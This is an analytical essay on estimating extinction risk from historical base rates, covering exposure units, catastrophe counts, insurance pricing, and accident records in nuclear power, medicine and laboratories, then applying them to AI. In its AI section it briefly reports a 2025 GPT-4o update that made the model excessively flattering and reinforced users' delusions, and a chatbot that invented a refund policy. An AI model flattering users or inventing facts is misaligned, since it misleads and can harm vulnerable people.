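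For most of agriculture's history, such a mechanism is hard to imagine. A crop disease or an epidemic among the farmers of western Asia could not have reached people in the Americas or Australia. Regular contact across the Atlantic began with Columbus in 1492. If we start counting in 1500, as a round date for worldwide contact, agriculture's exposure falls 95%, from 10,525 years to 526, and its 30-year bound rises from 0.85% to 16%.

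Even 1500 may be too early. Britain founded its first colony in Australia in 1788, and counting from then gives 238 years of exposure and a bound of 31%.

The same cut affects the three bounds for the whole list very differently. The table's per-technology bound uses only the fifteen technologies that arrived after 1500, while its per-technology-year bound also includes the years since 1500 for the nine older ones.

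| Counting unit | Exposure since 1500 | 30-year bound, full record | 30-year bound, since 1500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology | 15 | 11.7% | 18% |
| Calendar year | 526 | 0.85% | 16% |
| Technology-year | 6,943 | 0.17% | 1.3% |

The argument for the exclusion is that exposure means opportunity for the event to happen. If farming could not have killed everyone in 3000 BC, humanity's survival that year is no evidence about farming's dangers in a connected world. Contact opened a new route for harm. Two of the worst epidemics of the past 500 years, one of them smallpox, struck Mexico within decades of the Spanish arrival.

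One objection is that a danger need not spread if it arises independently in many places. *Let's go fishing* reports at least eleven regions where people domesticated plants or animals independently. A flaw in farming, such as a tendency to exhaust the soil, could have ruined each region without contact between them. This objection is weak for extinction, because such a flaw would also have had to kill the many people who did not farm.

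The objection that this test needs a list of possible mechanisms is harder to answer. A forecaster who counts only the years with a known route to extinction can no longer bound the risk from dangers that nobody has thought of. The forecaster must also apply the test equally to every entry, and no one has yet described how the wheel or lean production could kill everyone, so a strict test removes both. If only the computer and biotechnology passed, the per-technology bound would be 78%.

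For an estimate of AI risk, the case for excluding the early years is still stronger. The dangers people fear from AI depend on worldwide connections, so thousands of years without such connections provide little evidence about them. A forecaster who wants to allow for unknown dangers can also give the figure for the full record, provided they state the assumption that isolation made no difference.

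### A catastrophe count that starts in 1500

The right start date also depends on how severe the event is and how complete the records are. Both matter in a calendar-year estimate in *Base Rates for Catastrophe*, by the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt. Steinhardt used Wikipedia's lists of wars, famines, epidemics and other disasters to count events, whatever their cause, that killed at least 1% of the world's population in less than ten years. The 17 events were eight famines, five wars and four epidemics, none directly caused by a technology. Eleven have occurred since 1500, which gives the headline rate of about 2% a year.

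Steinhardt's table gives a date for every event, so anyone can recompute the rate from another starting point. The figures below run to 2026 because no event on that scale has happened since the count.

| Record starts | Catastrophes | Years to 2026 | Rate per year | Chance over 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AD 1 | 16 | 2,025 | 0.8% | 21% |
| 1500 | 11 | 526 | 2.1% | 47% |
| 1900 | 4 | 126 | 3.2% | 61% |
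| After the Second World War | 0 | 81 | 0% (upper bound 3.7%) | 0% (upper bound 67%) |

Every row uses the same unit, but the observed rate ranges from zero to 3.2%. Steinhardt distrusts the early centuries because of reporting bias. Recorded catastrophes become more frequent in the 1500s and again in the 1900s in every category, including famine, which better farming should have made rarer. Including years with poor records makes the rate too low, because all of those years count in the denominator while some of their disasters are missing from the numerator. This concern does not apply to extinction, which could not have been overlooked.

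Two statistical tests found no clear sign that the rate changed from decade to decade between 1500 and 1900, but it fell after about 1950. On a wider count, which includes events that killed 0.1% of humanity, the first half of the 20th century had nine famines and five major wars, and the second half had one of each. Steinhardt thinks the improvement in food supply may last but is less confident about peace. A rate averaged from 1500 onward therefore includes a period that may have ended.

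Starting in 1500 also removes the two worst events in the table. The Black Death killed 27% of humanity in the 14th century, and the Plague of Justinian killed 15% in the 6th. The deadliest event since 1500 is the Second World War, at 3.1%. Both plagues happened before worldwide contact, so a rule that suits extinction would wrongly exclude years when disasters short of extinction were clearly possible.

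For disasters that kill 10% of humanity, Steinhardt therefore extrapolates from smaller ones. Among disasters that kill more than 1%, one that is ten times as deadly is roughly a tenth as common. That gives a probability of 0.2% a year, or about 5% over 25 years. Counting directly from AD 1 gives two such disasters in 2,025 years, about half that rate, and counting from 1500 gives none.

In *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, the published version of the essay, Steinhardt also asks whether economic growth would measure exposure better than years do, but doubts that the data fit that measure.

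### How long before a technology counts as survived?

Counting by technology avoids most arguments about start dates, since the internet is one technology whether it began in 1969 or 1995. But a technology must reach some minimum age before it counts as a success, because an invention announced last week has had little time to cause a catastrophe. That minimum should match the period that the estimate covers. As *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* notes, avoiding extinction for a set period is different from avoiding it for good.

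Freitas-Groff's estimates from past inventions cover two such periods, the first ten years after an invention and the first fifty. The inventions came from a Wikipedia timeline, and one qualified if Freitas-Groff could think of a story in which it threatened something like extinction. Freitas-Groff then sorted them into categories meant to be fairly distinct. The stated rule refers to whether one invention made an earlier one obsolete, which probably means that an invention and its replacement belong in the same category.

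The estimate uses the Jeffreys prior, a starting belief about the unknown chance p that gives each value a weight proportional to 1/√(p(1 − p)). This favours values near 0 and near 1, and its average is 50%. After n inventions without an extinction, the average becomes

0.5/(n + 1) = 1/(2 + 2n).

The Jeffreys prior has the same effect as adding one imaginary trial to the record and counting it as half an extinction. Laplace's rule adds two trials and counts one as an extinction, so its figures are nearly twice as high when n is large. For the list of 24, the Jeffreys prior gives 2.0% and Laplace's rule gives 3.8%.

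Freitas-Groff's tables give percentages, so the number of trials behind each one has to be inferred from the formula. For example, 4.5% is 1/22, which implies 10 trials. The upper bounds in the same tables use a different formula and imply the same numbers of trials.

| What counts as one trial | Risk within 10 years | Inferred trials | Risk within 50 years | Inferred trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
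| A category of threatening inventions | 4.5% | 10 | 5.0% | 9 |
| A single threatening invention | 0.5% | 91 | 0.6% | 81 |
| A threatening invention, by the second definition | 5.9% | about 7.5 | 6.3% | about 6.9 |

For the second definition, Freitas-Groff took the share of today's emerging technologies that people plausibly regard as extinction risks and used it to estimate how many past inventions would have seemed as threatening. This is why the inferred counts are not whole numbers.

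Counting categories instead of single inventions multiplies the risk by about eight. This is the splitting problem again, and the right estimate depends on whether AI is a new category or another invention in an existing category. Superhuman AI seems much closer to a new category, which favours 4.5% over 0.5%. Freitas-Groff's weighted averages of the three estimates are 3.6% for ten years and 3.9% for fifty. Freitas-Groff thinks these are probably too high because the calculation starts from 50% and ignores all other evidence, such as how long humanity has existed.

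Lengthening the window from ten years to fifty raises Freitas-Groff's estimate of the risk only from 4.5% to 5.0%. If the hazard were constant, the fifty-year risk would be 21%. The estimate rises so little because the method counts each invention as one trial, however long the window is. The longer window changes only which inventions are old enough to qualify. Presumably one category and ten single inventions were between ten and fifty years old, so they dropped out, and 1/22 became 1/20.

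Nine categories have gone through years 11 to 50 without an extinction, so the same formula applied to that period alone gives a risk of 1/20, or 5.0%. Subtracting one figure from the other would wrongly put it at only 0.5%. Combining the 5.0% with 4.5% for the first decade gives 9.3% for the full fifty years, nearly double the published figure. The result depends on whether the fifty years are treated as one trial or two, just as the earthquake forecasts depended on how the seismologists divided a decade.

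Each row of the next table includes only those of the 24 listed technologies that have reached a given age, and gives the estimated risk for a new technology up to that age.

| Minimum age | Technologies that qualify | Estimate, 1/(2 + 2n) | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 24 | 2.0% | 11.7% |
| 30 years | 23 | 2.1% | 12.2% |
| 50 years | 22 | 2.2% | 12.7% |
| 100 years | 19 | 2.5% | 14.6% |
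| 200 years | 12 | 3.8% | 22% |
| 1,000 years | 8 | 5.6% | 31% |

Raising the minimum age from 10 years to 100 removes five technologies and adds half a percentage point to the estimate. The minimum starts to matter at around 200 years, because so many of the listed technologies are newer than that.

Freitas-Groff offers some evidence for a short window. Among American cars and drugs, essentially all serious defects were discovered within ten years. The drug data come from a 2017 study of products approved between 2001 and 2010, so they could not have revealed a problem that takes thirty years to appear. A car model also stays much the same after it leaves the factory, whereas a technology keeps changing. The computers of 1955 passed a ten-year test but had little in common with those of 1990.

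Extinctions of other species show how slow the process can be. North America lost 57 of its 86 larger mammal species between about 50,000 and 10,000 years ago, mainly because of human hunting, though climate change contributed. In Steinhardt's simplified account, hunting on the large continents kept death rates above birth rates, and the species died out over several millennia. A count of this kind taken fifty years after the hunters arrived would have included nearly all of those species as survivors.

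## Do real accident records follow time in use?

A record without extinctions cannot show whether danger builds up with time in use, but ordinary accidents are common enough to provide some evidence. In most of the industries examined here, accidents rise and fall with the amount of use, such as the number of reactors running or the hours people spend in a laboratory. The number of years since a technology appeared is a poor substitute for these measures. The rate per unit of use often falls as an industry gains experience, but the evidence for this is much weaker for the worst accidents than for minor ones.

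### How actuaries choose a unit

An insurer sets a premium by multiplying a rate by a number of units, and loses money if the unit tracks the danger poorly. Actuaries call this unit the exposure base. In *Notes on Exposure and Premium Bases* (1929), Paul Dorweiler recommended one that varies roughly in proportion to the hazard, as measured by losses. In their textbook on insurance pricing, Werner and Modlin also put this criterion first, and add that the unit should be practical to measure and that insurers should be careful about replacing one already in use.

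Proportional means that two units carry twice the expected loss of one, other things being equal. A house insured for two years has twice the expected loss of the same house insured for one, so home insurers count house-years. A $200,000 house has a higher expected loss than a $100,000 house, but not necessarily twice as high, so insurers use the amount of cover to adjust the rate per house-year. *Exposure Bases Revisited* (Bouska, 1989) makes the same distinction for drivers. Age affects the risk, but a driver who is twice as old does not usually cost twice as much to insure.

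A forecaster can treat the age of a technology in the same way. If they think new technologies are more dangerous than old ones, they can still count technology-years, as long as they apply a higher rate to a technology's early years.

Even a good unit is only a proxy for the true exposure, which Bouska thinks nobody can know. A car's chance of a collision ranges from almost zero in a locked garage to high on a crowded street with a drunk driver. Insurers still charge by the month, averaging over these differences, which works as long as people's habits stay much the same. Convenience also affects the choice of unit. For product liability, the number of products in use would be the best measure, but few manufacturers know it, so insurers use sales.

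Some risks have no good unit of exposure. Bouska lists fifteen things that may affect the risk of claims against a company's directors and officers, and doubts that a company with twice as many directors has twice the exposure. Bouska suggests this may explain why insurers were reluctant to offer the cover.

### A test of proportionality

Whether a unit is proportional to accidents is something we can test. Suppose that

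accidents = c × exposure^b.

Taking logarithms turns this into a straight line:

log(accidents) = log(c) + b × log(exposure).

An analyst with figures for several firms, countries or periods can plot the logarithm of accidents against the logarithm of exposure and measure the slope, b. If b is 1, doubling the exposure doubles the accidents, so the rate per unit is constant and the unit passes the test. If b is 0.5, doubling the exposure raises accidents by only 41%, so the rate per unit falls as exposure grows. If b is above 1, the rate rises. When the exposure is a technology's age, b is the exponent k in the age^k formula.

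Insurance disputes provide simpler checks. American insurers base premiums for workers' compensation, which covers injuries at work, on payroll. Bouska describes two building firms with the same number of employees and the same expected injuries, one of which pays union wages. That firm pays a larger premium because its payroll is larger, although its medical claims should be no higher. A study in Oregon in the 1980s found that, among medium-sized employers, losses per dollar of premium were 11% lower at high-wage firms and 12% lower at unionised ones. Insurers kept payroll as the basis for premiums and adjusted the rates. The dispute was over an error of about a tenth, whereas the three units for technology differ by a factor of up to 70.

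### Nuclear power: safer reactors, but more of them

The usual unit for nuclear power is the reactor-year, which is one reactor operating for one year. Rose and Sweeting (2018), in *Severe Nuclear Accidents and Learning Effects*, tested this unit by plotting each country's known accidents against its reactor-years. If the danger is proportional to reactor-years, and accidents are equally likely to become public everywhere, the points should lie near a straight line through zero, which appears as a line with a slope of 1 on the logarithmic plot.

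Accident counts for every country except the United States fit a line of about 3.7 accidents per thousand reactor-years. The United States had 54 accidents, compared with about 15 expected at that rate. Rose and Sweeting could not tell whether American reactors had more accidents or more of their accidents became known.

The reactor-year works less well as a unit over long periods, because the accident rate per reactor has changed. In *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2015) compiled 174 accidents between 1946 and 2014 at nuclear plants and elsewhere in the fuel cycle, such as mines and enrichment facilities. They included events that killed someone or caused at least $50,000 of damage, but estimated the rate using only those that cost at least $20 million. The rate of these costlier accidents per reactor fell from the 1970s, dropped significantly after the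 Chernobyl disaster of 1986, and then roughly levelled off. Wheatley and colleagues estimated the 2014 rate at 0.002 to 0.003 accidents per reactor per year, or one every 330 to 500 reactor-years.

Counting by calendar year gives the opposite trend. According to *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012), civil nuclear power had 0.55 incidents a year from 1957 until the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, then 3.6 a year until Chernobyl, and slightly more than 2 a year afterwards. Because nuclear power is a single technology, these are also its rates per technology-year. At these rates, it had about 12 incidents in its first 22 years and roughly 90 in its first 54, so the total grew a little faster than the square of its age.

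The two studies used different lists of accidents, but their results differ mainly because the number of reactors grew. Rose and Sweeting count about 420 by the mid-1980s, up from a handful in the 1950s. Individual reactors became safer, but nuclear power as a whole had more accidents because there were more of them. Technology-years give a year with five reactors the same weight as a year with 400, so this record does not support using them to measure exposure. The same objection applies to the list of 24.

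### The rate depends on what counts as an accident

Rose and Sweeting counted 14,766 reactor-years up to the end of 2011. The next table shows how much the rate varies with the definition of an accident.

| Definition of an accident | Accidents | One accident per |
|---|---|---|
| Damage of at least $20 million, since 1990 (Wheatley and colleagues) | not stated for this period | 290 reactor-years |
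| Level 2 or above on the international scale of nuclear events (Rose and Sweeting) | 16 | 920 reactor-years |
| Core melt in a power reactor, with Fukushima counted once (Rose and Sweeting) | 4 | 3,700 reactor-years |
| Core melt in a power reactor, with Fukushima's three reactors counted separately | 6 | 2,500 reactor-years |

A core melt, in which the fuel rods melt, is the most severe kind of reactor accident. Rose and Sweeting counted the three at Fukushima as one because the same earthquake and tsunami caused them all. Their 95% confidence interval is wide because there are so few cases, running from one core melt in 1,442 reactor-years to one in 13,548. For a world with 443 reactors, they expected about three more core melts within 25 years, with an interval from 0.8 to 7.7.

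Engineers had produced their own figures by listing the ways a reactor could fail and estimating the probability of each. An American government study of 1975 estimated one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years, which lies outside that interval. Later estimates for particular reactors varied widely, and the most pessimistic, about one in 2,900, was close to the historical rate. Specialists in the method told Wheatley and colleagues' side of the debate that the low estimates did not simply reflect overconfidence, because many of these analyses were meant to cover only normal operation or faults that begin inside the plant.

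The evidence that operators learn from experience also depends on how an accident is defined. On a long list that includes relatively minor accidents, Rose and Sweeting found that the rate fell from 0.01 per reactor-year in 1963 to 0.004 in 2010. For the 16 more serious incidents, the rate stayed near 0.001 per reactor-year after the first 500 reactor-years, with no clear sign of learning. The four core melts were too few to test. The evidence for a falling rate is therefore strongest when minor accidents are included, and these matter least to a forecast of extinction.

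### When the number of accidents is proportional but the damage is not

Accidents also became smaller on average after Three Mile Island, but the worst ones became more extreme. Wheatley and colleagues found that the median cost of accidents above the $20 million threshold fell from $283 million before 1980 to $77 million afterwards. Fukushima alone accounts for almost 60% of the damage from all 174 accidents.

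They model the costs since 1980 with a Pareto distribution, in which the chance that an accident costs more than x is proportional to x^(−α). They estimate α at about 0.55, so accidents above a given cost are only about 3.5 times as common as accidents above ten times that cost. For comparison, Steinhardt's figures for disasters that kill more than 1% of humanity imply a factor of roughly ten.

When α is below 1, the average cost is mathematically infinite. In practice, the average never settles, because a longer record is likely to include an accident that costs more than all the earlier ones combined. The typical total damage from n accidents grows in proportion to n^(1/α), or about n^1.8. Doubling the number of reactor-years doubles the number of accidents but multiplies the typical total damage by about 3.5. The number of accidents can therefore be proportional to reactor-years even when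 losses, which actuaries care about, are not.

Wheatley and colleagues note that better safety systems often suppress small failures but make extreme ones larger or more frequent, and they ask whether this happened in nuclear power after 1980. They estimated a 50% chance of another accident at least as costly as Fukushima within 50 years, a risk that the falling accident rate alone does not show.

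### Early failures in dams and medicines

Dams are most likely to fail while the reservoir is first being filled and in the few years after, though floods and ageing can destroy a dam at any time. The first filling puts the full pressure of the water on the foundations and the embankment, and can reveal leaks or weak ground. Dividing all failures by all dam-years would therefore understate the risk from a new dam and overstate it for most old ones.

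Medicines show a weaker version of this pattern. A 2017 study by Downing and colleagues, which Freitas-Groff used to justify a ten-year window for inventions, followed all 222 new drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved from 2001 to 2010. Janet Fricker reported for the website ecancer that the drugs had 123 safety events: three withdrawals, 61 prominent "boxed" warnings and 59 public safety notices. Within ten years of approval, 30.8% had at least one event. The median time to the first event was 4.2 years.

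The median follow-up was 11.7 years, according to MDedge, a medical news site. If the hazard had been constant and the cumulative risk had reached 30.8% by year ten, half of the first events in those 11.7 years would have come within 5.2 years. Half actually came within 4.2 years, which suggests that the hazard fell slowly with age. This corresponds to a k of about 0.8 in the age^k formula.

*From preclinical promise to regulatory reality*, a review of treatments for acute injuries, cites a longer study that found more late discoveries. In that study, half of all new boxed warnings came within seven years of a drug's introduction, and the chance of a new warning or a withdrawal reached 20% over 25 years. The half that came after year seven weakens Freitas-Groff's claim that essentially all serious defects appear within ten years. If half of the 20% risk also fell in the first seven years,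 k would be about 0.6. This estimate is probably too low, because newer drugs had less time to show late problems.

The 30-year upper bound from the list of 24 would be about 0.5% with k at 0.8 and about 1.3% with k at 0.6. These figures apply only if the danger of extinction from a technology changes with the technology's age as drug warnings do, and nobody has shown that it does.

The rate also depends on which events are counted. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval* reports that 36 of 52 cancer drugs given accelerated approval between 2011 and 2020 later had a safety action, after a median of 2.2 years. That is 69%, more than twice the share in Downing's study. But the count includes routine additions to the list of warnings, which 33 of the drugs received, and regulators withdrew only two drugs for safety reasons.

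These dates show when regulators acted, which may be years after the drug first harmed someone. Most of the trials behind FDA approvals enrol fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less, according to MDedge. If none of 1,000 patients has a given side effect, the risk could still be as high as 0.3% by the rule of three, which would mean up to 3,000 cases if a million people took the drug. Enrolling more patients would reveal rarer side effects, but a six-month trial of any size would miss a harm that takes five years to develop. Following 1,000 patients for six months and following 50 for ten years both provide 500 patient-years, but the larger trial is better at detecting rare early harms and the longer one at detecting delayed harms.

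### Coal and aircraft: one record, two trends

A change of denominator can reverse a conclusion. The risk analysts Edmund Crouch and Richard Wilson gave an example from American coal mining that the psychologist Paul Slovic later made well known. Between 1950 and 1970, accidental deaths fell sharply per ton of coal but rose slightly per worker. Both statements are correct, because

deaths per ton = deaths per worker ÷ tons per worker.

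As each miner produced more coal, deaths per ton could fall without the work becoming safer. Deaths per ton are useful for comparing coal with other fuels, but a miner would want to know deaths per worker.

*Fatality Rates and Regulatory Policies in Bituminous Coal Mining, United States, 1959-1981* (Weeks and Fox, 1983) found no decline in the fatality rate of underground miners from 1950 to 1969. The rate fell significantly between 1970 and 1980, following a major safety law in 1969. Deaths increased again in the early 1980s, when the government relaxed its rules and employed fewer inspectors. Coal mining was already an old industry in 1950, so this record does not fit a hazard that falls steadily with age. A forecaster who expects a technology to become safer should identify who will make it safer and whether their efforts might end.

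Aviation has a similar problem with distance. Insurers charge airlines for liability cover by the passenger-mile, according to Bouska, but most fatal accidents happen around take-off and landing. If all of them did, a 3,000-mile flight would be as dangerous as a 300-mile flight, but its risk per mile would be a tenth as high. Switching to longer routes would then lower the rate per mile without making any flight safer. Accidents would be proportional to departures, and time in the air would matter only for dangers that can arise while cruising. This is the distinction between a step risk and a state risk, applied within a single journey.

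### Laboratory infections: three rates and a dispute

In 2014 the US government paused funding for experiments that might make influenza and some other viruses more dangerous. Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, supported the pause and used two records to estimate how often workers in high-containment laboratories infect themselves. American laboratories that handled dangerous pathogens reported four infections in 2,044 laboratory-years. Laboratories at one government institute had three infections in 634,500 hours of work, equivalent to about 317 people working full-time for a year.

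In *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*, the virologist Ron Fouchier, who carried out such experiments in Rotterdam, divided the same four infections by about 70,000 person-years instead. The record covers seven years, and about 10,000 people a year had permission to enter the laboratories.

| Infections | Exposure | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2,044 laboratory-years | 0.2% per laboratory-year |
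| 4 | 70,000 person-years of permitted access | 0.006% per person-year |
| 3 | 317 person-years of full-time work | 0.9% per person-year |

The last two rates are both per person-year, but one is 166 times the other. If the risk per hour had been the same in both records, each person with access would have spent only about 12 hours a year in the laboratory. In *Reply to “Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets”* (2015), Lipsitch and Inglesby objected that people with access vary greatly in how much time they spend there, and argued that hours worked are a better measure. Two forecasters can therefore both use person-years and still measure very different exposures. Unreported infections may also explain part of the gap between the two rates.

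Lipsitch and Inglesby combined their infection rates with the chance that an infection spreads worldwide, and estimated the risk of causing a pandemic at 0.01% to 0.1% per laboratory-year, or 0.05% to 0.6% per full-time worker-year. They presented these figures as illustrations for work on a transmissible influenza virus, and listed reasons why the estimates might be too high or too low.

Fouchier concluded that his laboratory would cause an infection that spread to others less than once in 33 billion years. The change of unit explains very little of this low estimate. Ten people had access to the laboratory, so at a yearly risk of 0.006% per person, its risk of an infection would be about 0.06% a year, a third or less of the average laboratory's. The estimate is so low mostly because Fouchier also reduced the risk to account for protective equipment, vaccines, antiviral drugs and quarantine.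 He assumed several of these reductions without direct data.

Lipsitch and Inglesby called some of these reductions arbitrary. They added that the historical infection rate already reflects vaccines and prompt treatment for many pathogens, so subtracting their benefits counts them twice. None of the four infections involved a virus, and Fouchier concluded that the risk was below 1 in 2,044 per laboratory-year. Lipsitch and Inglesby pointed out that, by the rule of three, the record excludes only rates above about 3 in 2,044.

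A small risk per laboratory can add up to a large total risk. *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections* notes that 14 laboratories were working in 2017 on bird flu viruses modified to spread through the air between mammals. Over 30 years, they would accumulate 420 laboratory-years and, at Lipsitch and Inglesby's rates, a 4% to 34% chance of causing at least one pandemic. Counting this research as one technology for 30 years would hide how the risk depends on the number of laboratories.

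### Harm that arrives late

All of these rates assume that harm appears soon after the exposure that caused it, but in coal mining much of the harm takes years to appear. According to Legal Planet's *Killer Coal* (2015), accidents kill 20 to 25 of every 100,000 American miners a year. Black lung, a disease caused by years of breathing coal dust, has contributed to the deaths of more than 75,000 miners since 1968, or about 1,600 a year. At the accident rate above, accidents would kill that many only if the industry had at least six million miners. Someone who judged a new mine by its first few years of accidents would miss most of the deaths.

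Insurers have met the same problem with products. Bouska calls it a temporal mismatch. Insurers measure a manufacturer's exposure by its sales, so the measured exposure falls to zero if the manufacturer closes, even though products already sold can go on injuring people. Asbestos was an extreme case, because the diseases it causes often appear decades after someone breathes in the fibres. Courts sometimes required insurers to pay under policies that began after the victim had stopped working with asbestos.

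A technology can also have a clean record because nobody knows where to look for the harm. Manufacturers introduced chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) around 1930 as a safe replacement for toxic refrigerants. The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland showed in 1974 that these gases could destroy the ozone layer, and scientists reported a hole in it over Antarctica in 1985. An analyst in 1970 would have recorded 40 years of use without a global disaster, although much of the gas that later did the damage was already in the air.

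If harm takes L years to appear, the last L years of a record provide no evidence about it. With a delay of 30 years, the list of 24 technologies loses only 716 of its 53,036 technology-years, so its bound barely changes. Recent technologies lose a much larger share of their record. The internet keeps only one of its 31 years, and the eight technologies from the automobile onwards drop from 617 technology-years to 381, which raises their 30-year bound from 13.6% to 21%.

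### How far accidents can inform us about extinction

The frequency of small failures is evidence about extinction only if the same causes could produce both. Under Wheatley and colleagues' Pareto distribution, accidents at least a thousand times as costly as Fukushima would be only about 45 times as rare as accidents at least as costly as Fukushima. But a reactor contains a limited amount of radioactive material, so above some cost, the distribution describes accidents that cannot happen. Other technologies may have no such limit, or may be able to cause extinction in ways unrelated to their ordinary accidents.

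Accident records also reflect the improvements people make after accidents. Wheatley and colleagues describe how the nuclear industry changed after failures. A fire at Windscale in Britain in 1957 led engineers to adopt several barriers against the release of radiation. After Three Mile Island, operators built full simulators of individual control rooms, and Fukushima encouraged designs that can cool a reactor for long periods without mains power. People survived each accident and could apply what they had learned to other reactors.

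Nobody could learn from an accident that caused extinction. The hazard could still fall with experience if smaller accidents or testing revealed the fault first. But if the first serious failure caused extinction, the years of safe operation before it would not have provided the kind of lessons that made reactors safer.

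## In what unit should AI's own exposure be measured?

AI has not caused an extinction so far, but its record in calendar time is too short to rule out even a large risk. The record could start in 1956, when the field began, in 2012, when deep neural networks overtook other methods in image recognition, or in late 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. The last column of the table uses Sevilla and Erdil's time-invariant rule.

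| Record starts | Years to 2026 | 95% upper bound, next year | 95% upper bound, next 30 years | Estimate, next 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1956 | 70 | 4.2% | 72% | 30% |
| 2012 | 14 | 19% | 99.8% | 68% |
| Late 2022 | 4 | 53% | Over 99.99% | 88% |

Even the longest record of AI leaves an upper bound of about 4% a year on the chance that AI causes an extinction. That bound would fall to 1% only if AI went without causing one until about 2256. The estimates are high because the record is short, not because of anything AI has done. Adding AI to the list of 24 technologies would increase the technology-years by only 0.1%, so it would barely change the bound calculated from the whole list.

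Counting calendar years also gives 1960, when a few laboratories ran AI programs, the same weight as 2026. Measuring exposure by how much people use AI would correct this but create other problems.

### Models, users, agent-hours, tokens and computing power

Insurers who cover AI face the same choice of unit, for losses far smaller than extinction. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, propose a pricing formula for AI agents, which are systems that plan and act with little human oversight. The core of the formula is

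expected loss = severity × probability × exposure.

Insurers usually approximate exposure by a company's size or revenue. Trout and colleagues consider this crude, because a company that occasionally summarises documents with a bot has much less exposure than one running many customer-service agents. They would rather count the requests a company sends to a model, or the tokens (fragments of text) the model processes. The model's provider could report these figures automatically, much as a device in a car reports mileage to a motor insurer.

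Each possible unit suits a different kind of danger. Counting models suits a flaw that arises in training, because every copy of a model has it. But developers also change models after release, and a count of models would leave out those changes. In 2025, for example, OpenAI updated GPT-4o in a way that made it excessively flattering, to the point of reinforcing some users' delusions, and reversed the change a week later.

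Counting users suits misuse, since each new user might be an attacker. According to Trout and colleagues, user counts measure how widely people have adopted AI but not how intensively they use it, and they miss almost all business use. Agent-hours would suit failures that happen while a system acts alone, although in one hour an agent may do work that would take a person a few minutes or several days.

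Tokens measure intensity of use more directly, but not consistently. Some models use many times more tokens for slightly better answers, while more efficient models do the same work with fewer. Google's total is inflated because the company runs AI on every search. Computing power also covers training, which matters if a system could cause harm before its release. But better methods let developers get more from the same computing power, so equal amounts in 2016 and 2026 don't represent equal exposure.

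### Why past use is soon dwarfed by future use

Trout and colleagues built an index of AI use from the numbers of ChatGPT and Gemini users, daily ChatGPT messages, tokens processed and business spending on access to models. The index rose about 19-fold between 2023 and 2025, or roughly 350% a year. Business spending alone rose 25-fold.

At that pace, use grows 4.5-fold each year. If growth is steady, accumulated use grows at the same rate, doubling every five and a half months. The latest year then accounts for 78% of all use so far, and the next year will add three and a half times as much as all previous years combined.

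When future exposure equals past exposure, the upper bound is 95%. So if the danger is proportional to use, the upper bound based on all AI use so far is 95% for the next five and a half months and over 99.99% for the next year.

Growth this fast cannot last for decades, but the bound would be high even without it. If use stayed at today's level, the next year would add about one and a half times as much use as the entire past, and the bound for that year would be 99%.

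The number of AI users cannot exceed the number of people, but agent-hours and tokens could keep growing even after everyone uses AI, because one person can run many agents. If use grew by a steady percentage each year, counting percentage increases in use, as Davidson did for research effort, would give the same result as counting calendar years.

### Do AI incidents rise in proportion to use?

Trout and colleagues looked for an AI equivalent of road deaths per mile driven. They combined reports in a public incident database, lawsuits, and OpenAI's and Anthropic's disclosures about content and accounts they had acted against into an incident index. The index grew by about 100% a year from 2023 to 2025, but use grew faster, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80% over the two years. The ratio fell in 44 of the 45 versions they calculated with one or two data sources left out.

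The test used for other industries can also be applied to their growth figures. In that test, an exponent b of 1 means that accidents rise in proportion to exposure. With only two dates, b is the logarithm of the growth factor for incidents divided by the logarithm of the growth factor for use.

| Incidents | Use | Growth in incidents | Growth in use | b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined index | Combined index | 3.8-fold | 19-fold | 0.45 |
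| Public incident database | Business spending | 2.2-fold | 25-fold | 0.24 |
| Lawsuits | Business spending | 3.0-fold | 25-fold | 0.34 |
| OpenAI's content moderation | ChatGPT messages | 5.1-fold | 5.8-fold | 0.93 |

The last row covers only 2024 to 2025, but it is the only one in which both counts come from the same company. In that row, incidents rose almost in proportion to use. Moderation may have found a larger share of violations in 2025 than in 2024, which would raise b. In public databases, b may be too low because journalists may stop reporting failures once they become routine.

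None of these values is reliable. The index has only three yearly data points and mixes actual harm with misuse that the companies prevented. Trout and colleagues consider the data too noisy for strong conclusions. The lead author's employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, sells AI insurance, so it has an interest in showing that the risk is manageable.

Even if the combined index is right, AI's past record is weak evidence about the next few years. If the number of incidents doubles every year, the next year will bring about as many as the entire past. If the danger of extinction grew at the same rate, the upper bound on the probability of extinction that year would be 95%. The worst incidents are also becoming more serious. Trout and colleagues contrast an airline chatbot that invented a refund policy in 2022 with lawsuits over deaths in 2025.

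In an earlier attempt, Freitas-Groff divided the number of critical incidents by the number of AI companies. An incident was critical if it killed or nearly killed many people, or seriously disrupted a country or the world. The published rates imply five such incidents among about 14,500 companies founded since 1982 (0.03% per company) and one among nine major companies (11%), so the rate depends mostly on which companies are counted.

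Freitas-Groff also extrapolated from deaths in AI incidents to the chance of eight billion deaths. The estimated yearly chance ranged from zero to 0.01%, depending on the assumed statistical distribution, and no distribution passed a test of fit. Freitas-Groff warned that the data were too sparse for any real extrapolation, because at most a few dozen incidents had involved deaths.

### A billion uses may be only one trial

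Dividing by use also assumes each use is a separate chance of disaster. According to Trout and colleagues, three companies provide the models behind more than 80% of deployments, so a defect in one model could harm thousands of businesses at once. They also describe weaknesses common to all models and failures that arise when many agents interact.

Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, reach a similar conclusion from the insurance market. They compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions, using companies' public statements. They judge that invented answers meet the usual conditions for insurance, partly because one customer's loss is often independent of another's. They also judge that the failure of a major model provider does not meet those conditions, because the losses would happen at the same time. None of the products publicly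 offered to cover such losses across many insurers.

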